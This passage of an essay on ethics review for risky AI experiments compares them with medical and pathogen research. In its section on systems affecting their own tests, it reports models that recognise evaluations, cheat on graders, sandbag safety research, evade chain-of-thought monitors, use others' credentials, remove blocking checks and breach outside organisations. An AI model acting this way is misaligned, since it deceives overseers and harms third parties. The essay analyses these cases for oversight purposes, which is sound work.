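The known risks to the volunteers looked similar to those of an ordinary phase 1 trial. The most serious was Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, which followed roughly one or two in 10,000 infections. But Zika can also spread through sex and from a pregnant woman to her fetus. Among infected pregnant women in a US registry, 6% had a fetus or infant with birth defects, and a Brazilian study found abnormalities in 42%. Someone who had not agreed to take part might therefore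 face a much larger risk of serious harm than the volunteers did.

The panel concluded that risks to third parties are "only reasonable if they can be reduced to near-zero", because these people generally cannot know about the risks, protect themselves or consent. Researchers can often meet this standard for malaria by keeping volunteers in a clinic until they test negative. Some have also held malaria trials in cities without the mosquitoes that carry the disease, according to *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies*. For Zika, the panel did not know how long a volunteer would remain infectious. One study had found the virus in semen 93 days after infection, but most trials of this kind confine people for at most ten days.

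One option was to enrol only women. A volunteer who could become pregnant would then have heard and accepted the risks herself, and would be less likely than a man to infect a sexual partner. But the plan would still have relied on participants to use contraception and be honest about their sex lives.

The panel advised against running the trial at that time. Panel members writing for The Hastings Center say the main reason was that the trial had no clear social value, since it might not have led to a vaccine much sooner. Greater value could have justified more risk to the volunteers, but the panel wanted the risk to outsiders to be near zero however valuable the trial was. In *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018), Shah and other panel members proposed a new review mechanism to deal with such questions in advance. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University later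 ran a Zika infection trial, starting with women who were not pregnant.

### A hundred victims and no participants

AI tests have already affected people and organisations that never agreed to take part. In July 2026, agents being tested by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, acted against a real person who maintains software that others use. Anthropic has disclosed that its models breached three outside organisations during tests.

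Under SACHRP's criteria, a board could properly consider both cases, at least if the harm was more than trivial. The agents acted during the experiment, so the causal link was direct. Foreseeability is harder to establish, because SACHRP accepts that researchers can't ordinarily foresee something that has never happened. That might excuse the first developer whose model leaves a test and attacks a stranger, but it wouldn't excuse developers whose models do the same later.

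A much larger accident would be harder for a board to weigh. If an AI experiment had a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming a million outsiders, the expected number of people harmed would be 100. In a phase 1 trial where 80 volunteers each had a 1% chance of serious harm, the expected number would be 0.8. But a board that listed only risks to participants would list none for the AI experiment.

An experiment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster would probably hurt nobody, so a developer could repeat it many times without harm and wrongly conclude that it was safe. If the industry ran 100 such experiments a year for ten years, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 10% (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰).

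This example also shows a weakness in any cap on the risk to each person. Each of the million outsiders faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. If the harm is death, this is close to an American's chance of dying on the roads in a year. A board that followed SACHRP and ignored the ordinary risks of daily life might ignore this one too, because it would consider each person's risk separately. A cap for AI experiments should therefore also limit the expected number of victims. To keep that number below one, the chance of the accident would have to be less than 1 in a million.

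Test runs without incident could hardly show on their own that the chance is so small, so the reviewer would have to rely mainly on containment, as the managers of malaria trials do. Containment should be easier to require for AI in one respect, because isolating a computer mostly takes money and time, while confining a volunteer for three months is a serious hardship. Proving that the isolation works would be harder than requiring it.

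### Would compensation be enough?

A developer could promise to pay anyone its experiment harmed. Compensation suits harms that are small and easy to trace. If an agent broke into a company's server, the developer could pay for the repairs and the staff time. Compensation suits HIV studies less well, because a participant's partner might have to prove where the infection came from and reveal a private relationship. *Ethical considerations for HIV remission clinical research* raises but does not answer the question of whether researchers would have to pay a partner who became infected.

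For very large harms, the developer may be unable to pay. Suppose the accident in the example kills a million people and a court values each life at $13 million, close to the figure the US Department of Transportation uses to decide whether safety measures are worth their cost. The developer would owe $13 trillion, which no company has. A government could instead charge for the risk in advance. At the estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident, the expected toll is 100 deaths, so the charge would be $1.3 billion per experiment, which would give the developer a strong reason to make the experiment safer. But if the true chance were 1 in a million, the charge should be $13 million, and nobody can yet measure such chances well enough to know which figure is right.

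Payment also does not remove the moral objection. A researcher who infected a stranger on purpose could not make it acceptable by paying them afterwards. Compensation should be a duty in addition to other protections, because an injured bystander deserves help even when the researchers did everything properly.

### Asking the community

In *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, Steel (2026) examines whether researchers need permission from the people around a study. He reports that Holly Fernandez Lynch, a member of the Zika panel, argues that bystanders matter morally as much as participants. Yet US regulations set no specific limit on the risks a study may impose on bystanders, and do not require their consent. One way to remove the inconsistency would be to ask every bystander for consent.

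Steel thinks requiring bystanders' consent would make research impossible. Each person would have to consent individually, so any one of them could stop a study by refusing or by withdrawing later. Almost every trial affects its neighbours in some way, even if it only makes parking harder. He also rejects the principle that nobody may impose a risk without consent. A driver puts every pedestrian she passes at slight risk, but if she stays at home, she very slightly raises the chance that her floor will collapse on the person downstairs. If both the pedestrian and the neighbour had a veto, she could neither drive nor stay at home.

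Steel's argument works best for small risks that people impose on one another every day. Pedestrians often drive too, and they benefit from a society in which others can. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people is not an everyday risk, and the people who bear it can't impose anything similar on the developer. His examples show that bystanders don't need a veto over every risk, but they don't justify leaving bystanders unprotected from an experiment like this.

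A community could decide as a group, perhaps by a vote, but someone would first have to decide who belongs to it. In 2016, voters in the Florida Keys took part in a non-binding ballot on a trial release of genetically modified mosquitoes. About 58% across the county supported it, but about 65% opposed it in Key Haven, the neighbourhood chosen for the trial. Both the county and the neighbourhood could claim to be the community that should decide. The release eventually went ahead in other parts of the Keys.

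A mosquito trial takes place in a particular area, but an AI agent that reaches the internet can harm someone in another country as easily as someone near the data centre. Nearby residents may care about the data centre's noise and electricity use, but they have no special claim to decide whether an experiment goes ahead, because a breach is no more likely to affect them than anyone else.

### Permission from the state

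Steel thinks researchers in a democracy usually have the community's permission already, if they follow the law. Voters can lobby for stricter rules, and the officials who enforce the rules answer to voters. He accepts that a democracy may fail a persecuted minority so badly that it cannot give permission on that group's behalf. But he would keep such exceptions narrow, because every state has marginalised groups and a stricter test would leave no government with authority over anything.

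This is a better basis for AI experiments than a local vote, but developers can't simply cite it to justify what they do now. Drug trials follow detailed rules that legislatures and their agencies wrote for them. Few laws specify what risks an AI training run may impose on outsiders, and the public seldom hears about the riskiest runs until something goes wrong, so people can't easily organise against them. Developers would have much stronger authority if a legislature had considered such experiments and allowed them than if it had never discussed them.

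A government can also represent only its own people. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal belonged to an American company, and Australians can't vote in Californian or US federal elections. The UK AI Security Institute has a better claim to public authority than a company does, but someone who maintains software used on British computers may live outside the UK.

Steel compares people whose government cannot speak for them to an unconscious patient with no relatives. Doctors can treat such a patient if waiting would do harm and almost anyone would want the treatment, but they should wait if the choice depends heavily on the patient's values. By this test, Steel would allow a study of roof coatings that keep houses cool, even where nobody could give permission for the community. If researchers are unsure what a fair democratic process would decide, he considers that a strong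 reason not to proceed.

Steel does not discuss AI, but the comparison can be extended to foreigners whom an AI experiment puts at risk. People disagree deeply about whether companies should build more capable models. A developer could reply that waiting also does harm, because better models might speed up medical research or help hospitals defend their networks. This is a reason to do the experiment where it can't reach outsiders, not to expose them to it.

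### Research on more dangerous pathogens

US reviewers of experiments that make viruses more dangerous are concerned mainly with people outside the experiment. Biologists sometimes alter a virus to learn how it might spread more easily or escape a vaccine, and a laboratory accident with such a virus could start a pandemic. Many of these experiments have no human subjects, so an ordinary review board would not review them. The federal government has changed its approach to overseeing this research several times since 2017.

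| Measure | What it required | Whom it left out |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 guidance | Review by a government department before it funded work likely to create or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen | Privately funded work, and some vaccine development and disease surveillance |
| 2024 policy | Screening by researchers and their institutions, with departmental review of the most dangerous projects | Work without federal money, although the government encouraged laboratories to comply |
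| May 2025 executive order | A suspension of federal funding for dangerous work until a new policy was ready | Privately funded work, for which it asked officials to propose controls |
| July 2026 policy | A ban on federal funding for dangerous work, and outside review of work that might become dangerous | Laboratories that take no federal money |

Critics of the 2017 guidance complained that officials reviewed only a handful of projects, and in private. The 2024 policy covered more research, but the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement within 120 days. Universities had already written plans and procedures to comply with the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement took more than a year.

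That policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026), bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The term covers work that could seriously damage society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. Earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas this one considers the research's possible consequences, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026).

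A project that might produce one of these outcomes goes through several steps before it can receive federal money:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the project could meet the definition.
2. If it could, the scientist and a committee at the institution weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan to prevent dangerous results.
3. A single national review body examines the plan, normally within 90 days, and advises the funding agency.
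4. If the agency pays for the work, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

Scientists must stop work immediately if it may have become dangerous, and tell the funder within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal research money for up to five years. The national body may also audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists have declared harmless.

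Two of these rules would suit AI well. One could require a developer to stop and notify someone within 24 hours when a model turns out to be more dangerous than the approved plan assumed. The other, random audits of experiments classed as low-risk, would discourage developers from using that label just to avoid review.

The policy also departs from the Common Rule's exclusion by counting an "information hazard", meaning harm from the knowledge itself, among the serious consequences for society. The government has therefore decided that reviewers of pathogen research should consider how others might misuse a discovery. It could do the same for AI research, although the danger of political interference would be greater because AI affects many more areas of life.

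The policy is less helpful on unlikely disasters. It defines research with dangerous "potential" as work in which experts would expect the harmful outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. An experiment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a pandemic virus might not qualify, even if the virus would then infect millions. This exclusion spares reviewers from having to assess far-fetched dangers, but it also leaves out experiments in which a very small probability of disaster still means a large expected number of victims.

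Infectious disease experts have the opposite concern, that restricting carefully regulated research will leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). If they are right, the policy also puts people who never agreed to take part at risk, because some may die for lack of a vaccine. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products, and a footnote says reviewers should weigh that benefit, but someone has to predict which experiments will lead to a vaccine.

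The biggest gap is that laboratories that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight. The government acknowledges that stopping all such research would need new legislation, and a working group will look into it, according to Jones Day (2026). A government that copied this arrangement for frontier AI would miss most of the important experiments, because companies pay for those themselves.

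The policy doesn't ban funding for purely computational biology either, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor work that combines biology and AI. Officials may learn a good deal from monitoring, but it doesn't require researchers to get permission before they start.

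### Who could consent for a public?

The pathogen policy exists to protect outsiders but gives them little say. It encourages institutions to include local residents on their committees, but it reserves no place for an ordinary member of the public on the national body, which will consist of officials and experts in fields such as microbiology, ethics and law enforcement. The national body must publish a yearly account of its recommendations.

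Adding a few members of the public to a review board would improve its discussion, but its approval still would not amount to the public's consent. A medical review board decides only whether researchers may ask people to volunteer, and each person can still refuse. A board for AI experiments would decide whether researchers could proceed without asking the people put at risk. That is a greater power, so a legislature would have to grant it.

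Emergency medicine offers a partial precedent. US rules let researchers test some urgent treatments on patients who are unconscious and can't consent, such as people whose hearts have stopped. The researchers must first consult the community and publicise the study. Steel notes that the FDA expects them to consider the community's views but doesn't require them to follow those views. However, the patients might benefit from the trial, which is usually not true of bystanders to an AI experiment.

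Research on children is a closer match, because parents decide for someone who can't. When a study offers the child no benefit, many guidelines allow parents to accept only minimal risk, or slightly more. A legislature or board deciding for millions of strangers should have even less discretion than parents who know and love their child. Any law that authorised AI experiments should therefore limit both the risk to each person and the expected total harm.

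Advance notice could also protect bystanders to AI experiments better than it could those in the Zika trial. A woman who did not know that her partner had joined the trial could not protect herself, whereas a company told that a developer is about to test powerful hacking agents can update its software, watch its network more closely and have an emergency contact ready. The developer would have to describe the test without giving attackers useful details, and small organisations might lack the staff to respond. The developer would still have to keep the risk near zero for those organisations and for people in countries that had no part in the decision.

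## When the system being tested can affect the test

Reviewers need to know how a model will behave to keep the risk to outsiders near zero, and much of their evidence comes from tests. Drug reviewers can assume that a molecule acts the same whether or not anyone is watching. Volunteers and doctors may behave differently during a trial, but investigators can allow for that because the drug stays the same.

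An AI model can break this assumption by recognising a test and behaving differently, scoring well without doing the task, or acting outside the limits of the test. A model can do any of these without malice, because training rewards it for scoring well and each can raise its score.

### Recognising a test

The closest medical parallel is the placebo effect. Patients who expect a pill to help often feel better even if it contains only sugar, so investigators don't tell them whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. This works because the drug being tested has no expectations of its own. An AI model, however, may react to being tested, so testers would have to make a test look exactly like real use.

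AI models can often tell a test from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. The study collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. But because the study asked the question directly, it measured whether models can recognise a test, not whether they consider the question unprompted. The results also depend on the models having answered honestly.

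*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a 2026 post by OpenAI, reports a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. During one part of o3's training, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which it wrote, unprompted, that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI had not trained it on alignment tests. The share stayed at zero in tests of ability, so o3 was not simply calling every test an alignment test.

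The same researchers tracked "metagaming", a broader habit of reasoning about graders and oversight that the task doesn't mention. In a test that tempts a model to falsify a log, metagaming appeared in 54.9% of runs late in this training and misbehaviour in 95.2%. In the released model, the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. OpenAI said it could not yet tell whether safety training had worked or the model had stopped writing this reasoning down.

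Evaluation awareness has since spread and grown. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports that it rose in Chinese models from almost none to nearly the American level within months. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

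### Does recognition change behaviour?

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in comparable situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models did so less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The usual fear is the opposite, that models behave better in tests than in use.

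A model's belief about the test's purpose seemed to matter more than whether it noticed the test. Infobae reports that models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen also experimented with telling models about the test. Saying only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating the right or wrong purpose moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The study covers only six models, and its test only approximates real situations.

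Other results suggest the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a behaviour benchmark. Its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a few days on the work, tested one added sentence, and calls the result very tentative. If the pattern holds, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised as a test could understate its cheating almost fivefold.

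*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises similar disagreement among earlier studies. In some, changing a model's awareness that it was being tested changed its behaviour, but the direction varied between models. Another study found that adding or removing a model's written remarks about being tested had little or no effect.

This inconsistency makes the reviewer's job harder. If every model behaved 20 points better in tests, a reviewer could subtract 20 points, but nobody has found a correction that works across models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The evaluator was probably right to decline, and a review board would need the power to delay an experiment because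 of such a refusal.

### Exploiting the scoring

A volunteer may hide a headache to stay in a trial and collect the full payment. Investigators can check reported symptoms against blood tests, which the volunteer can't alter, and they can expect most other volunteers to be honest. But a model that runs code may have access to the software that grades its work, and all its copies may tamper with it in the same way.

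In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counted a run as cheating if Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task forbade. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software, and its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

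| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting a run in which the model cheated as a failure can understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, but counting the run as a success may credit it with an ability it lacks. Discarding these runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the estimates robust, and this left the outside evaluator more dependent on the developer. It still judged that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other scores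 that OpenAI supplied.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was open, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to hide them. In a small example that peralice found, Fable 5.2 appeared to cheat very little, and the runs that the automatic grader had flagged looked at first like the grader's mistakes. A closer reading showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

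A low score can also mislead, because a model that underperforms on a dangerous-capability test looks safer than it is, and the developer may then give it more access. OpenAI and Apollo tested versions of o3 by telling them that a high score would block deployment. The rate of misbehaviour under this condition rose from 1.7% late in capability training to 10.8% in the released version.

### Acting outside the test

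The closest medical comparison is the live polio vaccine, which researchers had to contain as well as give in small doses. But a virus spreads by routes that virologists can study beforehand, while an AI agent blocked on a task may keep trying new ones. An agent with access to its own records could also alter the evidence, whereas an escaped vaccine virus would not change antibody readings already taken from volunteers.

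Infobae reports that OpenAI's audits found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were blocking their progress, tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and made up records without telling the user. Some cases look more like misunderstandings. One agent switched off security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages applied to the alerts too.

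A model may also act recklessly because it mistakes a real situation for a test. Li and colleagues point out that models can behave badly when they take a scenario for a simulation without consequences. In 4.6% to 23.5% of the real situations that Hsu and Arnesen studied, models wrote that they were being evaluated. An agent that made this mistake on a live hospital network could do real damage.

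### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Developers try to catch all this by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 3, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information, and it had more control over what it wrote. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI said these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. It also said it had seen no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text.

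OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how much of that misbehaviour the monitors catch. Suppose an older model misbehaves 100 times and monitors catch 80 cases, while a newer one gets 40 flags. If the monitors still catch 80% of cases, the newer model misbehaved 50 times. If they now catch only 40%, it misbehaved 100 times, as often as the older model. The detection rate should fall less than this when a model's reasoning becomes less informative if the monitors also see its actions, but a reviewer would need to know the rate to check.

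One of Astra's faults got past the monitors. OpenAI researchers noticed that when the model worked on safety research, it abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, reports that the model met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the task was described as safety research and 16% when it was described as capabilities work. In most of the original sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. The OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams said there was no evidence that the model was acting strategically, and that it might find such tasks suspicious without wanting to refuse them. Even so, a developer that uses its models to check its safety evidence could get worse work without knowing it.

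AI models' reasoning may keep getting harder to follow. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that lets a model process information repeatedly before writing anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the design until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is unsafe, meaning it would misuse the access it is about to receive. Suppose also that safe models always pass the test. If the test exposes 90% of unsafe models, a pass lowers the chance to 2.4% (0.02 ÷ 0.82). If unsafe models usually recognise the test and behave well, so that it exposes only 20% of them, the same result lowers the chance only to 16.7% (0.16 ÷ 0.96).

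A clean result at one stage is therefore weaker evidence for the next stage than it would be in a drug trial. Even thousands of clean runs can only show that failures are rare when the model thinks it is being tested. Failures are usually more informative, though the Codex comparison shows they can exaggerate the danger. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of evaluation awareness with each safety result. A reviewer could go further and, before approving the next stage, require the developer to measure how much the model's behavior at the current stage differs between tests and real use.

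### Can other evidence fill the gap?

Researchers can look for evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a study of six openly available models in which simple measurements of this activity could distinguish tests from real use better than chance. In a 2025 experiment, researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with users. These methods address the problem most directly because they don't rely on what the model writes. But they require access that outside evaluators of commercial models seldom have, and results from smaller open models may not hold for the largest ones. OpenAI also warns that training a model against such measurements could teach it to avoid detection.

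Monitoring during training lets researchers compare saved versions of a model and see when a behaviour appeared, as they did with o3. It works best if developers do not penalise a model for reasoning that reveals misbehaviour, and METR commended OpenAI for avoiding this. It works less well as models write down less of their reasoning.

Evidence from real use avoids much of the artificiality of testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison also depended on real use. But somebody has to be exposed to a model before such evidence exists. Months of ordinary use may also reveal little about a rare situation in which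 a model could do great harm.

OpenAI now combines fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the limits of each. Using several methods is sensible, but they can all fail together if a model recognises the test, the audit and the monitor. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warned in a statement quoted by NPR that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching.

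### Reviewing experiments for the model's sake

So far, we have considered the model as a source of danger. Some people interested in AI welfare have suggested that it might also be owed protection as a research subject, under a policy modelled on the IRB. A regulator, a team inside the company or outside consultants could do the reviews, and the policy might be voluntary.

One version of the policy would have researchers do the following:

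- ask a model for its consent before potentially harmful procedures, with limits on when it may refuse
- avoid unnecessary deception, record the exceptions, and tell the model afterwards if that is cheap
- watch for signs of distress, and have a person decide whether to change or pause the experiment
- keep records that would allow compensation later.

The welfare argument starts from uncertainty about whether AI models can have experiences or interests that matter morally. If some can, deceiving them, trapping them in loops or confronting them with distressing scenarios may wrong them, possibly thousands of copies at once. Human research subjects gained protections only after serious abuses, and precautions that take little effort now could avoid repeating that history.

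A second argument concerns bargaining. A future model with aims its developer dislikes might reveal them in return for something it wants, but only if it believed the offer. If developers often made false offers in tests, the model would have good reason to suspect another test. Developers could promise never to make an offer they would not honour, even in an experiment. This promise would rule out few useful tests and could be worthwhile even if models feel nothing.

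Requiring a model's consent is much harder to defend. A developer can train a model to agree, so its agreement proves little about its interests. A model that was hiding something would have a motive to refuse the experiments that could expose it, and could justify its refusal with claims that nobody can check. A general rule against deception would also prevent many of the tests described above, since a realistic test works only if the model mistakes it for real use. Review boards for human research sometimes allow deception, usually with an explanation afterwards. Explaining a test to a model could backfire if the transcripts entered the training data and its successors learned from them what tests look like.

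Critics can also object that experiments are a small part of a model's existence. If models can suffer, ordinary use may cause far more suffering than research does. This supports considering welfare in both settings, though it weakens the case for starting with a research committee.

Animal research offers a better precedent than human research. Animals can't consent, so US committees ask whether researchers have considered alternatives and whether they could use fewer animals or cause less pain. Reviewers of AI experiments could likewise ask whether 100 runs of a distressing scenario would answer the question as well as 10,000. They could judge whether the extra runs served a purpose without settling whether the model can suffer. But if a disturbing or deceptive test were the only way to find out whether a model would attack a hospital, protecting the patients should come first, because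 they can certainly be harmed.

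## What ethics review costs, and whether it protects anyone

Some critics of medical review boards believe that the boards cause more deaths than they prevent, which would make them a poor model for reviewing anything else. Two books make this case. In *The Censor's Hand* (2015), Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that research rarely does participants serious harm and that boards decide without clear rules or much accountability. In *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023), Simon Whitney, a physician at Baylor College of Medicine, puts less blame on board members than on the regulators, lawyers and administrators who make them cautious. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (Pearce, 2026) proposes that terminally ill patients should decide for themselves which trials are too risky, while boards make sure the patients have the facts.

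Critics say that review boards are slow and expensive, that they disagree with one another, that they have expanded into harmless research, and that nobody has shown they prevent harm. These charges need separate answers, because a board's speed doesn't determine whether it prevents harm.

### Delay and expense

Hunter (2015), replying to critics in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, reports that applications to ethics committees in New South Wales spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012. The committees had them for 45 of those days and the researchers for the other 32, presumably while making changes. In *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"* (2026), Pearce cites a large multi-site study in which the median time from a kickoff call to approval was 216 days, though researchers may have spent some of that time writing the application.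 He also cites a project that cut a board's turnaround from 63 days to 18.8, so about six weeks of the original wait was avoidable.

The cost of getting a study approved varies widely. *The high costs of getting ethical and site-specific approvals for multi-centre research* compares two Australian studies. Approvals took 38% of the budget of a national evaluation of hand hygiene, but only 2% of the other study's budget. One review body wanted 30 paper copies of the hand hygiene application, more than 7,000 pages in total, although it knew another body had already approved the study.

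Boards aren't responsible for all of this. The Australian costs include getting permission from each site. *Bureaucracy stifles medical research in Britain* describes three trials. Two got ethical approval fairly easily, but the researchers found the health service's separate permissions complex and inconsistent. In *Chat-IRB?*, Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) blame understaffed board offices, but also incomplete applications and researchers who are slow to answer questions. In *Navigating the institutional review board approval process*, experienced investigators waited 29 days for approval and less experienced ones waited 97, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

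### The estimate of lives lost

The best-known attempt to count the deaths from delay concerns ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase in heart attack patients. Between 1985 and 1987, doctors enrolled about 17,200 patients in 16 countries. The two treatments together cut deaths from heart and blood vessel disease over the next five weeks by 42%.

British doctors could enrol a patient after merely mentioning that the treatment was part of a study, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. Britain recruited about 6,000 patients and the United States about 400. In 2011, Whitney and Schneider estimated that the trial would have finished eight months sooner if American doctors had enrolled as many patients a month as British ones. They then multiplied four numbers:

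19,633 eligible US patients a month × 5.6% fewer deaths × 8 months × 75% uptake ≈ 6,600 lives

The published total is 6,538, and the small difference is probably due to rounding. The 75% is the increase in the share of eligible patients who received the treatment, measured about ten years after the trial. Doctors adopted the treatment gradually, but the formula still works if they would have adopted it at the same pace starting eight months earlier.

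The eight-month delay is the weakest number because it is based on the assumption that the consent form caused the whole difference in recruitment. Rory Collins, one of the trial's leaders, had assumed a delay of six months, which would give about 4,900 deaths. If American doctors had enrolled as many patients per head of population as British doctors, the delay would have been 20 months and the total about 16,500 deaths. According to the magazine City Journal, estimates for this trial range from 3,600 to 10,000 deaths.

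A board spent none of the eight months reviewing the trial. Hunter argues that researchers owe patients a proper explanation whether or not a regulator demands one, so much of the delay came from an ethical duty and not from the procedure for enforcing it. Using the same formula, he calculates that a 77-day review would have led to 2,087 deaths. Counting only the 45 days with the committee reduces this to about 1,200.

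But ISIS-2 was exceptional, as Whitney and Schneider acknowledge. Few trials find a treatment that saves so many people from such a common illness. Delaying a trial with negative results can also lead to deaths, though Hunter says it does not. The 1989 trial of heart-rhythm drugs saved lives by showing that a treatment already in use was killing people.

Hunter also points out that researchers do other work while they wait, so review hardly reduces the total amount of research. But a result that arrives 77 days late can't help patients who died in those 77 days. Christie and colleagues estimated that a two-month delay caused about 60 more cancer deaths a year in Australia, based on better survival saving about 360 more people each year. Their estimate assumes that all of the improvement came from research and that Australian committees delayed all of it, but many of the advances came from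 abroad.

None of these estimates subtracts the lives that review may have saved. They show that delaying an important trial can kill many people, but not that review boards do more harm than good.

### One protocol, many boards

Researchers can test boards' consistency by sending the same protocol to several of them. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) reports the results for an observational study at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted the study from review, 31 gave it a quick review, ten required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days. Most of the revisions boards requested concerned the wording of the consent form.

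*Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (2001) examined a more serious case, a trial comparing two ways of ventilating critically ill patients. Of 16 boards, one waived consent, five allowed consent by telephone, and three allowed researchers to enrol prisoners.

Defenders reply that federal rules leave boards some discretion and that local conditions differ. Hunter describes an international study whose researchers complained that a New Zealand committee was overzealous, and he observes that it may have been the only committee to notice the risks. Disagreement alone can't show which board was right, and it is as much a reason to worry about lenient boards as strict ones. But local conditions can hardly explain why reviewers at one clinic exempted a study that reviewers at another clinic in the same health system considered too dangerous. Federal rules now send most federally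 funded multi-site studies to a single board, which avoids such contradictions but doesn't show that the board's decision is correct.

### Harmless research

Social scientists have complained for years that boards treat interviews and questionnaires like medical experiments. The historian Schrag started a blog in 2006 to collect material on the subject (Schrag, 2011). The psychologist Murray Dyck argues that researchers should be responsible for their own ethics, except possibly in a small proportion of cases.

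The most famous dispute is about a hospital checklist. Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University worked with intensive care units in Michigan to prevent infections from catheters, the tubes that doctors insert into large veins. The checklist had five simple steps for doctors, such as washing their hands and cleaning the patient's skin with antiseptic. Within three months, the median unit's infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero. There was no comparison group, so the checklist may not have caused the whole drop.

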